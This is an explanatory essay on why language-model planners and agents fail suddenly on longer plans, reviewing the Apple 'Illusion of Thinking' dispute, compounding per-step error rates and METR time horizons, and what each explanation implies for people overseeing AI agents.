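# Why language-model planners fail suddenly on long plans, and what this means for overseeing AI agents

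## Plans, steps and what counts as a sharp drop

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Engineers have written planning programs since at least the early 1970s. Language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do a lot of planning too, when someone asks them for an itinerary, a bug fix or instructions for a robot.

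A language model that solves nearly all short planning problems of some kind may solve almost none when the plans are somewhat longer or the situation is somewhat more complicated. Researchers disagree about why, partly because they use the word "sharp" to mean different things. The cause matters to anyone who gives an AI system long jobs and checks only part of the work, because it affects whether twenty good steps are a reason to expect forty.

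Much of the best-known evidence comes from models of 2024 and 2025, and the plan lengths at which they failed are a poor guide to where current models fail. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, find that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

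### A small planning task

The usual teaching example is Blocksworld, which has a table, some coloured blocks, and a hand that holds one block at a time. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes a task that starts with the red block on the blue one and the yellow block on the orange one. The blue and orange blocks are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have the orange block on top of the red one.

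The hand has four possible actions. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) sets out their rules in a formal language, which in plain words come to this (a block is "clear" when nothing lies on it and the hand is not holding it):

| Action | What must hold first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | It is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds it |
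| Put down a block | The hand holds it | It is clear and on the table; the hand is empty |
| Stack a block on another | The hand holds the first; the second is clear | The first lies on the second and is clear; the second is no longer clear; the hand is empty |
| Unstack a block from another | The first lies on the second and is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds the first; the second becomes clear |

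Yellow is on top of orange, so the hand cannot pick up orange yet. The shortest solution is to unstack yellow from orange, put yellow down, pick up orange, and stack orange on red.

In standard planning terms, a *state* is the full list of facts that hold at one moment, such as "red is on blue" and "the hand is empty". An *action* changes some of those facts, and its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold for the action to be possible. The *goal* lists only the facts that must hold at the end; in this example, it doesn't specify where yellow ends up. A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds at the end.

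GPT-4 wrote six actions for this task. Two of them, taking the red block off the blue one and setting it on the table, were legal but unnecessary. Valmeekam and colleagues counted the answer as a success because the test required a valid plan, not the shortest one. From here on, *plan length* means the number of dependent steps the task requires, which is four here, regardless of how many a model writes.

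The four steps are dependent because each makes the next one possible, so two workers could not split them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies the same idea to larger jobs, counting a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than as one thousand-hour task.

Planning is also more than listing subgoals because steps depend on one another. Suppose block C is on A, B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that moves C aside and puts A on B has achieved half the goal, but must now undo it because B cannot move while A is on top. To avoid this, the planner has to work out before moving A that B must go onto C first.

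### Making a plan and carrying it out

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separate planning, which is deciding which steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. Most tests mix the two. To isolate execution, they gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common five-letter words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't have to decide what to do or recall anything from training.

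Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet by turn 15 the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. A failure on a long task therefore does not by itself show that a model could not find the plan. Sinha and colleagues suggest that errors in execution explain a much-discussed case from 2025, in which models solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles but failed on large ones. Their experiment shows only that execution can break down on its own, not how much it contributes to any particular planning failure.

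A second distinction is whether the model gets feedback as it acts. In most Blocksworld tests, the model reads the problem and writes the whole plan in one go. If the third move is illegal, the model isn't told, and every later move assumes a state that never came about. An *agent* is a language model that acts in repeated turns, using tools and seeing the results. If it tries to move the orange block too early, it learns that the move failed and can try something else.

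Feedback gives the agent a chance to repair mistakes, but the agent's actions take effect before anyone has seen the rest of the plan. Some actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message, are hard to undo. A written plan does no damage until somebody carries it out, and a program can check all of it first, as the PlanBench software does.

Results for models that answer directly may not carry over to *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This lets a model try a move, detect that it fails and start over before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested it on Blocksworld, with the rules in the same plain English ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model).

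### How researchers score long tasks

The *success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed, so it depends on what counts as success. Under *all-or-nothing scoring*, one wrong part fails the whole run. A model that gets 99% of its steps right, with errors falling at random, completes only 37% of 100-step runs without a mistake, so the same behaviour can be scored as 99% or 37%. All-or-nothing scoring suits Blocksworld, where an illegal move stops the plan, but it is less suitable for a forty-page report, which can still be useful with one wrong date.

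The *hazard* is the chance that a run fails at the next step or minute, given that it has not failed yet. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. If the hazard is constant, a run that has lasted an hour is just as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just begun. Hazard differs from the *per-step error rate*, the chance of doing a given step wrongly, because an agent may recover from an error. An agent that makes errors on 5% of its steps but corrects most of those errors has a hazard well below 5% per step.

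Steps are hard to count in ordinary work, so METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, such as 50%. It is not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### Three meanings of "sharp"

Suppose an agent gets each step wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other steps, and can never repair an error. Its chance of completing *n* steps correctly is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. A second agent, for comparison, also has a 1% error rate for the first 20 steps, but its error rate then jumps to 10%.

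| Steps | Success, 1% error throughout | Success, 1% error rising to 10% after step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 82% | 82% |
| 40 | 67% | 10% |
| 80 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 160 | 20% | close to 0 |
| 320 | 4% | close to 0 |

**Steep as plotted.** In the weakest sense, a drop is sharp if success falls quickly along whatever axis the chart uses. The agent with the steady 1% error rate can meet this standard. A tester who tries only 10, 100 and 1,000 steps will record success rates of about 90%, 37% and 0.004%, which look like a cliff even though nothing about the agent changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, observes that on the logarithmic length axis of METR's charts, the smooth decline from a constant hazard looks S-shaped, with a plateau, a fall and a floor.

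How sharp a drop looks also depends on the unit on the axis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

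By a stricter standard, a drop is sharp only if success falls faster than it would with a constant error rate per step. Ord points out that with a constant rate, doubling the length squares the success rate, so 90% becomes 81% and 50% becomes 25%. A doubling can therefore never lower success by more than 25 percentage points. The agent whose error rate jumps loses 72 points between 20 and 40 steps, which is more than a constant error rate could produce.

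The rule assumes the same error rate at every step, but collections of real tasks mix easy and hard ones. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% error rate per step on half of its tasks and 5% on the other half. It succeeds on 63% of tasks at 20 steps. Squaring that predicts 40% at 40 steps, but the true figure is 47%, because most of the hard tasks have already failed by step 20 and most of the remaining ones are easy. The overall success rate therefore falls more slowly than the rule predicts, even though the error rate per step is constant within each task.

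If the hazard is constant, the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the measure, put it at a quarter to a sixth, which means that success falls more gradually with task length than a constant hazard implies. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that, under a standard model of varying difficulty, such a gradual curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same tasks narrow the possibilities, but Zhao concludes that distinguishing a rising hazard from badly measured difficulty requires running the same task at several lengths. Controlled puzzles allow this, which is one reason to take them seriously even though they are artificial.

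The strictest sense of a sharp drop is a **phase transition**, a term from physics. It involves two quantities, the size of a system and another property that an experimenter can vary. The standard example in computing is satisfiability, where a problem has many yes-or-no variables and many random constraints, each on a few variables. The property to vary is the number of constraints per variable. As this ratio rises, the share of problems that have a solution falls from nearly all to almost none. *Theoretical analysis of optimization problems* (2008) defines the transition region as the range of ratios in which the probability of a solution is not close to one or zero. That range narrows around a critical value as the number of variables grows.

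Showing a phase transition therefore requires measurements at several sizes, not just one steep curve at a single size. Some physicists set a stricter standard. *What makes a phase transition?* (2010) questions whether even the satisfiability threshold should be called a phase transition.

The agent with a steady 1% error rate has no critical length. Its success rate falls from 80% to 20% as plans grow from about 22 to 160 steps. If the error rate were 0.1%, the same fall would occur between about 223 and 1,609 steps. Plan length grows about sevenfold in both cases, so greater reliability moves the drop to longer plans without making it proportionally narrower. This agent's curve can therefore look sharp on a chart without being sharp in either of the stricter senses.

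Some papers use "phase transition" loosely in their titles. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) look for drops of more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings of a task, and say they do not claim a transition in the physicist's limit of ever larger systems. Their settings vary the number of facts the agent must track rather than the number of steps, so the squaring rule does not apply directly.

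### Four explanations and what each asks of an overseer

Researchers have offered four main explanations for the drops. The test may produce them, if its scoring rule or a cap on answer length makes a gradual decline look sudden. A small chance of error at each step may add up, so that few long runs avoid an error. The problem may become much harder once its constraints pass a certain tightness. Or the model may fail to track changes in the situation and choose actions that suited an earlier state. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same experiment.

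An overseer, meaning the person or organisation that decides what an agent may do unreviewed and checks its work, would respond differently to each kind of drop. If the test produces the drop, the overseer would need a better test that marks individual steps and examines how the failed answers went wrong. In use, the same agent may decline quite gradually, unless a single wrong step makes the whole job fail.

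When errors multiply at a constant rate, step 80 is no riskier than step 8, so the overseer gets no special warning during a run. But the overseer can estimate the error rate on short jobs and use it to decide how long a job to allow. Checks along the way also help. With a 1% error rate, a reliable check halfway through a 40-step job means that a mistake in the first half requires redoing 20 steps but doesn't spoil the rest.

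Such checks do little when the problem itself has become hard. The warning sign then is how tightly the task's requirements constrain one another, which is already set before work begins. It may help to relax a requirement or to pass the problem to a *solver*, a conventional program that searches for a plan and guarantees that any plan it returns is valid for the description it was given.

An agent's loss of track can be detected during the run. Song and Cai tested two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, and compared the agent's written record of the situation with the true state after every action. In the failed runs near the drop, the record had typically gone wrong two steps before the first invalid action. An overseer who checks only whether each action is legal would miss the error during those two steps. Comparing the agent's record with the true state could catch it sooner,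 and keeping the record outside the model might prevent some of these errors.

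## First view: the test produces the collapse

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025; later at NeurIPS 2025) tested reasoning models on steadily larger versions of four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, whose result is at the centre of this argument. Success fell to almost nothing on all four. Critics soon replied that the models hadn't really collapsed and that Apple's way of testing them only made it look as if they had.

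The critics were right on some points, and Apple removed the affected results. But two of the remaining drops are hard to attribute to the test. One occurs in a puzzle that takes only 11 moves, and the other occurs at a few hundred moves, when the answer is still far below the length limit.

### What Apple tested and found

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
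| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line with one empty space, never moving backwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river; no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too | Grows roughly in line with *n* | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
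| Blocks World | Take apart two stacks and interleave their *n* blocks in one | Grows roughly in line with *n* | Near zero by 30 blocks, after a slower decline |

(The agents in River Crossing are theatrical agents, who worry that rivals will poach their clients.)

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and DeepSeek-R1, with their non-reasoning counterparts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the mode off and DeepSeek-V3. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and produce. A simulator replayed each list of moves. Answers got no partial credit, but a valid solution passed even if it was longer than necessary.

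On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest ones, both kinds failed almost every time, so the extra reasoning delayed the collapse to larger puzzles but didn't prevent it. Shin (2025), in a journal-club review also titled *The Illusion of Thinking*, objects that Apple drew the boundaries between easy, medium and hard after seeing the results, with no independent measure of difficulty. That criticism of the categories is fair, but the drop in success doesn't depend on where the boundaries are.

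The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter near the point of collapse, even though most runs were well below the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how reasoning scales. Lawrence Chan of METR, quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, thinks the models may instead have sensibly looked for alternatives to writing out thousands of error-prone moves. We can't tell which is right from token counts, because a model may write less whether it gives up or looks for a shortcut. Chan's reading fits a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi much better than a River Crossing puzzle with a solution of only 11 moves.

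In Apple's most surprising result, putting a solution procedure in the prompt didn't improve the models' success, and they still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. For Tower of Hanoi, the procedure was the standard recursive method: move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, then move the rest on top of it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them.

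Shin points out that the prompt told models they "can" use the procedure, not that they must. Critics suggested that supplying the Hanoi method added nothing because models already knew it. In response, Apple repeated the test with Checker Jumping and again saw no meaningful gain. The Hanoi test is better evidence about execution because its procedure involves no search. The Checker Jumping procedure tries possible moves one after another and backs out of dead ends, so a model following it still has to search for the solution.

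### The rebuttal that was a joke

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 10 June 2025). Its three main complaints were that long answers risked running into the output limit, that the scoring didn't distinguish a model that failed from one that stopped early, and that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen's acknowledgements credit Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing.

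Lawsen later said the comment was a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen's follow-up post, which calls the comment "obvious satire" that readers had taken seriously. The Decoder also reports that Lawsen called it a joke full of errors. Shin's journal club, which had discussed it as serious research, published a correction in November 2025. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used the news to defend Apple, whose findings he had supported from the start.

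The joke is a good reason not to cite the comment as an authority, but its arguments could still be right, so each one needs checking. The complaint about unsolvable puzzles is correct. Others have also made the general case in earnest. For example, *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) accepts that there is a cliff but argues that experimental artefacts confound Apple's explanation of it.

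### Did the models run out of room?

A limit on answer length can create a false collapse. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) describes a case from a logical reasoning test that used both familiar and invented operators. With a limit of 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on a familiar operator and 44% on an invented one called ZENT. Models wrote longer answers for the invented operators, and the limit cut them off. In the paper's main results, GPT-4o scores 100% on ZENT at the same depth.

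Tower of Hanoi looks like a natural place for the same problem because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Lawsen allows about 10 tokens per move, so the final list for *n* disks takes about 10 × (2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) tokens:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the final list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
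| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The objection is therefore right for 13 disks or more, where a complete list won't fit in the allowance even if the model does no reasoning first. Apple has since removed everything above 12 disks. But success had already collapsed by 8 or 9 disks, where the list uses less than a tenth of the allowance.

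An earlier version of Lawsen's comment explained the collapse by assuming that a model would write out the complete list of moves again at every step. This would exhaust the limit at around seven disks, close to where the collapse begins. Readers pointed out that models go straight to the final list on large puzzles. Lawsen accepted the correction in a revised version and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit.

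The revised version argues instead that models stop early of their own accord. It cites an informal replication in which a model stopped with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Such an answer would fail Apple's test even if every move it gave were correct.

Apple replies that the models made wrong moves early in their solutions. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255 on the 8-disk puzzle, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves on the 10-disk puzzle. An answer that was only cut short would have been correct up to the point where it stopped. The models may still have abbreviated some answers, particularly on the largest puzzles, but that can't explain errors a fifth of the way through an 8-disk solution.

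Two later experiments support Apple on this point. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, repeated the one-pass Hanoi test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without thinking, and on DeepSeek V3.1 and R1. They allowed 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached the limit. Success still fell to near zero within the range they tested, which ended at 8 disks. They ran each setting only once, so the exact shape of their curves means little, but cut-off answers cannot explain the failures.

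In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, first posted in July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tried to remove the need for long answers. They ran 10 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro at each size from 3 to 10 disks. At each turn, the model saw the current position and had to give only the next few moves, and the next turn started from the resulting position. Even with short answers, the model failed consistently from about 8 disks.

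Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of the model take turns, with a shared memory of the moves so far. The pair did worse, with trouble starting at 4 disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Su and colleagues let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. These models also fell into loops, and they collapsed at fewer disks than in the one-pass test.

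These step-by-step tests differ from Apple's in more than length. A model that writes the solution in one pass can continue a pattern it has begun or repeat one it learned in training, but a model that starts again from a half-finished position has to work out where in the pattern it is. The tests therefore show that short answers aren't enough to remove the 8-disk drop, but not that dividing up a long task is always harmful.

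Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, did much better when Lawsen asked them for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen says there were too few trials for firm statistics. Apple's response to such suggestions is that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the models' training data, so producing one is little evidence of reasoning.

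The results of the Lua test and Apple's own test with a supplied procedure are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Models could write down the Hanoi method in the Lua test, but being given the method in Apple's test didn't help them list the moves. Together, the results suggest that models struggle to carry out the method, at least in this puzzle. Someone who only needs the disks moved can have the model write a program and a computer run it, which is one reason later tests of models with tools have such different results.

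### The puzzles with no solution

For River Crossing, Apple used a boat for two people with two or three pairs, and a boat for three people with larger groups. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues state that at most three pairs can cross with a boat for two, and at most five with a boat for three. With a boat for four or more, any number of pairs can cross.

Every puzzle with six or more pairs in Apple's first version was therefore impossible. A model that correctly said so would have scored zero, just like one that made an illegal move. Checking the puzzles with a solver beforehand would have caught this mistake. Apple's revised paper keeps only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The stated reason is that the puzzle changes too much at six pairs, where it requires a boat that holds four.

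Apple defends the overall finding by noting that the models had mostly collapsed by three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. This answers the objection, because impossible puzzles at six pairs can't explain failures at three. The output limit can't explain them either, since 11 moves fit in a few lines.

In a sample of reasoning in Apple's appendix, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on an even smaller puzzle, with two pairs and a five-move answer. The model rejected several legal moves after wrongly concluding that they broke the rule about agents. It then settled on a plan whose third move left one actor on the far bank with the other actor's agent, and declared the plan correct. One example doesn't show how often this happened, but here the model misapplied the rule even though it had plenty of room to write out the answer.

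When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, again with 10 trials each, it did far better than Apple's models had. It reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to about 200 moves. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple used for two and three pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where it also used the most tokens.

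The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four makes the puzzle easy. Two complete pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and these two moves repeat until everyone is over. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the rule about other agents is never broken. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but a model that finds the pattern has almost nothing left to work out. Five pairs and a boat for three leave very little room for error.

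The replication does change what Apple's result means, though. Apple's three-pair collapse was a failure of particular models from early 2025, and a different model from the same year found puzzles of that type easy. The replication also shows that size is a poor measure of difficulty in this puzzle, since Gemini did worse on five pairs than on 100. (Its discussion says that more than five pairs with a boat for three should be easier than five. By its own solvability rule, those puzzles are impossible.)

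Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5-disk Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, almost perfectly, yet failed on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. They suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models had seen fewer examples in training. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Does pass-or-fail scoring create the drop?

The broadest version of the objection is older than Apple's paper and concerns a different kind of jump. Researchers had reported that some abilities were missing from small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones, and had called them "emergent". In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of measure. For example, if a sum counts only when every digit is right, larger models seem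 to learn addition suddenly. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave credit for getting more of the digits right, the improvement was gradual, according to Quanta Magazine.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, puts the argument in a general form. Suppose a model of size *s* has an underlying score *Z<sub>s</sub>*, and a test reports only the probability that this score is above a pass mark *τ*:

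*A<sub>s</sub>* = P(*Z<sub>s</sub>* > *τ*)

The underlying score can rise slowly and smoothly, for example as *a* log *s* + *b*, while the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the pass mark. The reverse can happen when the model stays the same and the puzzle grows. Answer quality may fall a little with each added disk, but the chart shows only the point at which the answers stop passing.

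Later work found that changing the measure doesn't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scoring on two multiple-choice exams with the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and with a standard measure of prediction error. On every measure, performance still began to improve once the model's training loss, its error at predicting text, fell below a certain level.

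*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied small models that had learned addition from different random starting points. It scored each model by its loss on the single token the model predicted worst, a measure with no pass mark. The models still fell into two groups instead of spreading out evenly.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as a jump. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the results would not meet the researchers' threshold for emergence, though most people would call the last increase abrupt.

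For Apple's puzzles, the position of the first wrong move is a finer, though limited, measure of the same answers. The failed Hanoi answers went wrong before the last few moves, typically in the first fifth of the moves on the 8-disk puzzle.

The models may still have been good at individual moves. A model that makes one mistake in its first 50 moves could be getting 98% of moves right, and the simulator can't sensibly mark later moves because they start from a position the model never legally reached. Apple's charts also make the effect of a steady error rate look more dramatic, since each step along the axis adds one disk, which roughly doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of its 8-disk attempts. By the squaring rule that Ord describes, a constant error rate would reduce this to about 3% at 9 disks, or less than one success in 25 attempts on average. A fall from 18% to zero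 from 8 to 9 disks is no evidence of a sudden change in the model. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds that accumulated small errors account for the drop in a modified version of the puzzle.

Other details fit a constant error rate less easily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10 disks. If each move had the same chance of error in both puzzles, the first mistake should come at about the same point on average. But individual runs vary a lot, so a few examples can't show that the averages differ.

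Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did test one possible source of error, the randomness with which a language model picks its next token. They set the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always take the most likely token. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, at 8 disks instead of 9 in Tower of Hanoi, and at 4 blocks in Blocks World, where its accuracy had been 44% with randomness on. The researchers conclude that random choice isn't the main cause.

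This is reasonable, but the most likely token can also be wrong, so the test doesn't rule out small errors that add up. It also provides little evidence about the sharpness of the drop. Each size of Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position, and at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Its success rate at any size will therefore be close to either 0% or 100%, and will drop sharply as size increases, whatever causes the failure.

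The scoring rule matters least in River Crossing. A model with a steady error rate would have to get about a quarter of its moves wrong to solve an 11-move puzzle less than once in 25 attempts, and no reasonable scoring rule would count that as good planning.

A separate problem, which Lawsen notes, is that Apple's original Blocks World prompt asked for the *minimum* sequence of moves, while the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest plan is much harder in general than finding some plan, so a model that followed the prompt would have attempted a harder task than the one Apple scored. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum", but still describes the goal as finding the shortest solution. Blocks World is the weakest evidence of a collapse among the four puzzles because it is unclear how much the wording affected the results.

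### Which objections hold up

| Objection | Verdict |
|---|---|
| River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution | Succeeds for those puzzles; fails as an explanation of the collapse at three pairs |
| Long Hanoi answers didn't fit within the output limit | Succeeds from 13 disks; fails at 8 or 9 |
| Models abbreviated their answers instead of making mistakes | Possible in some runs; fails as a general explanation, because wrong moves came early |
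| The Blocks World prompt asked for more than the test required | Succeeds as a criticism; its effect on the scores is unknown |
| Models can solve 15 disks by writing a program | Moves the drop, by handing the execution to a computer |
| One wrong move fails the whole answer | Moves the question from whole plans to single moves in Hanoi; explains little in River Crossing |

For an overseer, the last two rows matter more than whether the models Apple tested could "really" reason. An agent that can write and run a program may finish a long, regular job that it couldn't complete move by move, so a test without tools will understate its ability. When the agent has to carry out the steps itself and a single mistake spoils the result, the overseer needs to know how often the agent gets a step wrong and whether that rate changes as the job gets longer.

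## Second view: small errors multiply

On this view, longer plans fail more often because they give the model more chances to make a mistake that spoils the result, not because anything special happens at the length where success drops.

### From one step to many

Let *p* be the chance of getting a step right. If the steps succeed independently, the model gets the first two right with probability *p* × *p* and the first three with probability *p*³. If it can't repair mistakes, its chance of completing a plan of *n* steps is

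P(success) = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

To find the length at which success falls to a chosen level *s*, set *p*<sup>*n*</sup> equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides. This gives *n* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Steps done correctly | Length at 80% success | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

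When errors are rare, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes plans ten times as long feasible, but it would hardly show on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues use this formula to argue that short tests can give a false impression of slowing progress.

Others have used the same formula to argue that language models can't produce long, correct output at all. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the best-known version to a 2022 paper by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Miranda accepts the algebra but points out that the argument assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one.

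### Why a steady error rate can look like a cliff

Suppose a model makes each Tower of Hanoi move correctly with probability 0.999, a realistic figure for single moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave models the solution method and the current position and asked for one move at a time. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000, and adding disks barely changed the tested models' error rates.

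| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. On a chart of success against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse between 8 and 12 disks, even though no individual move has become harder.

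At the same error rate, success falls much more gradually in a puzzle whose solutions grow more slowly. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives an example with a 5% error rate. In its block-stacking puzzle, where solution length grows linearly with the number of blocks, the formula gives about 60% success at 10 blocks, compared with a measured 75%. In Tower of Hanoi, a 5% error rate would reduce success to 20% at just 5 disks.

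The models tested at Apple failed sooner than the model in the table. Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first wrong move on the 8-disk puzzle typically came near move 40, which implies an error rate of about 1.7% per move. At that rate, the models would have solved only 58% of 5-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost all of them. The comparison is rough because the figure of 40 is approximate, but it suggests that the models made more errors per move on the larger puzzle or had memorised the smaller one.

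### Ord's half-life hypothesis

In May 2025 Ord applied the same idea to real work. He hypothesized that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Each agent would then have a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon.

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't simply do two.

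The length formula implies that an agent's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. An agent with a half-life of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, and Ord considers its difference from one-third to be within the margin of error.

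Ord suggests that the pattern arises because long tasks contain many subtasks, failing any of which can end the attempt, and because agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. The subtasks can differ in length and difficulty, as long as the chance of completing them all depends only on the total time a human would need, whether an hour's work is counted as one task or as six ten-minute ones.

People's success rates seem to decline more slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it, so the gap is wider than he states. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes, or because the data mix people of different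 ability. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord replaced the constant hazard with one that falls during a task.

### What repair changes

If an agent makes errors on 1% of its steps and immediately repairs nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. The plan length at which it succeeds half the time rises from about 69 steps without repairs to about 693 with them.

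| Errors repaired | Lasting errors per step | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 69 |
| Half | 0.5% | 138 |
| Nine in ten | 0.1% | 693 |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 0.01% | 6,931 |

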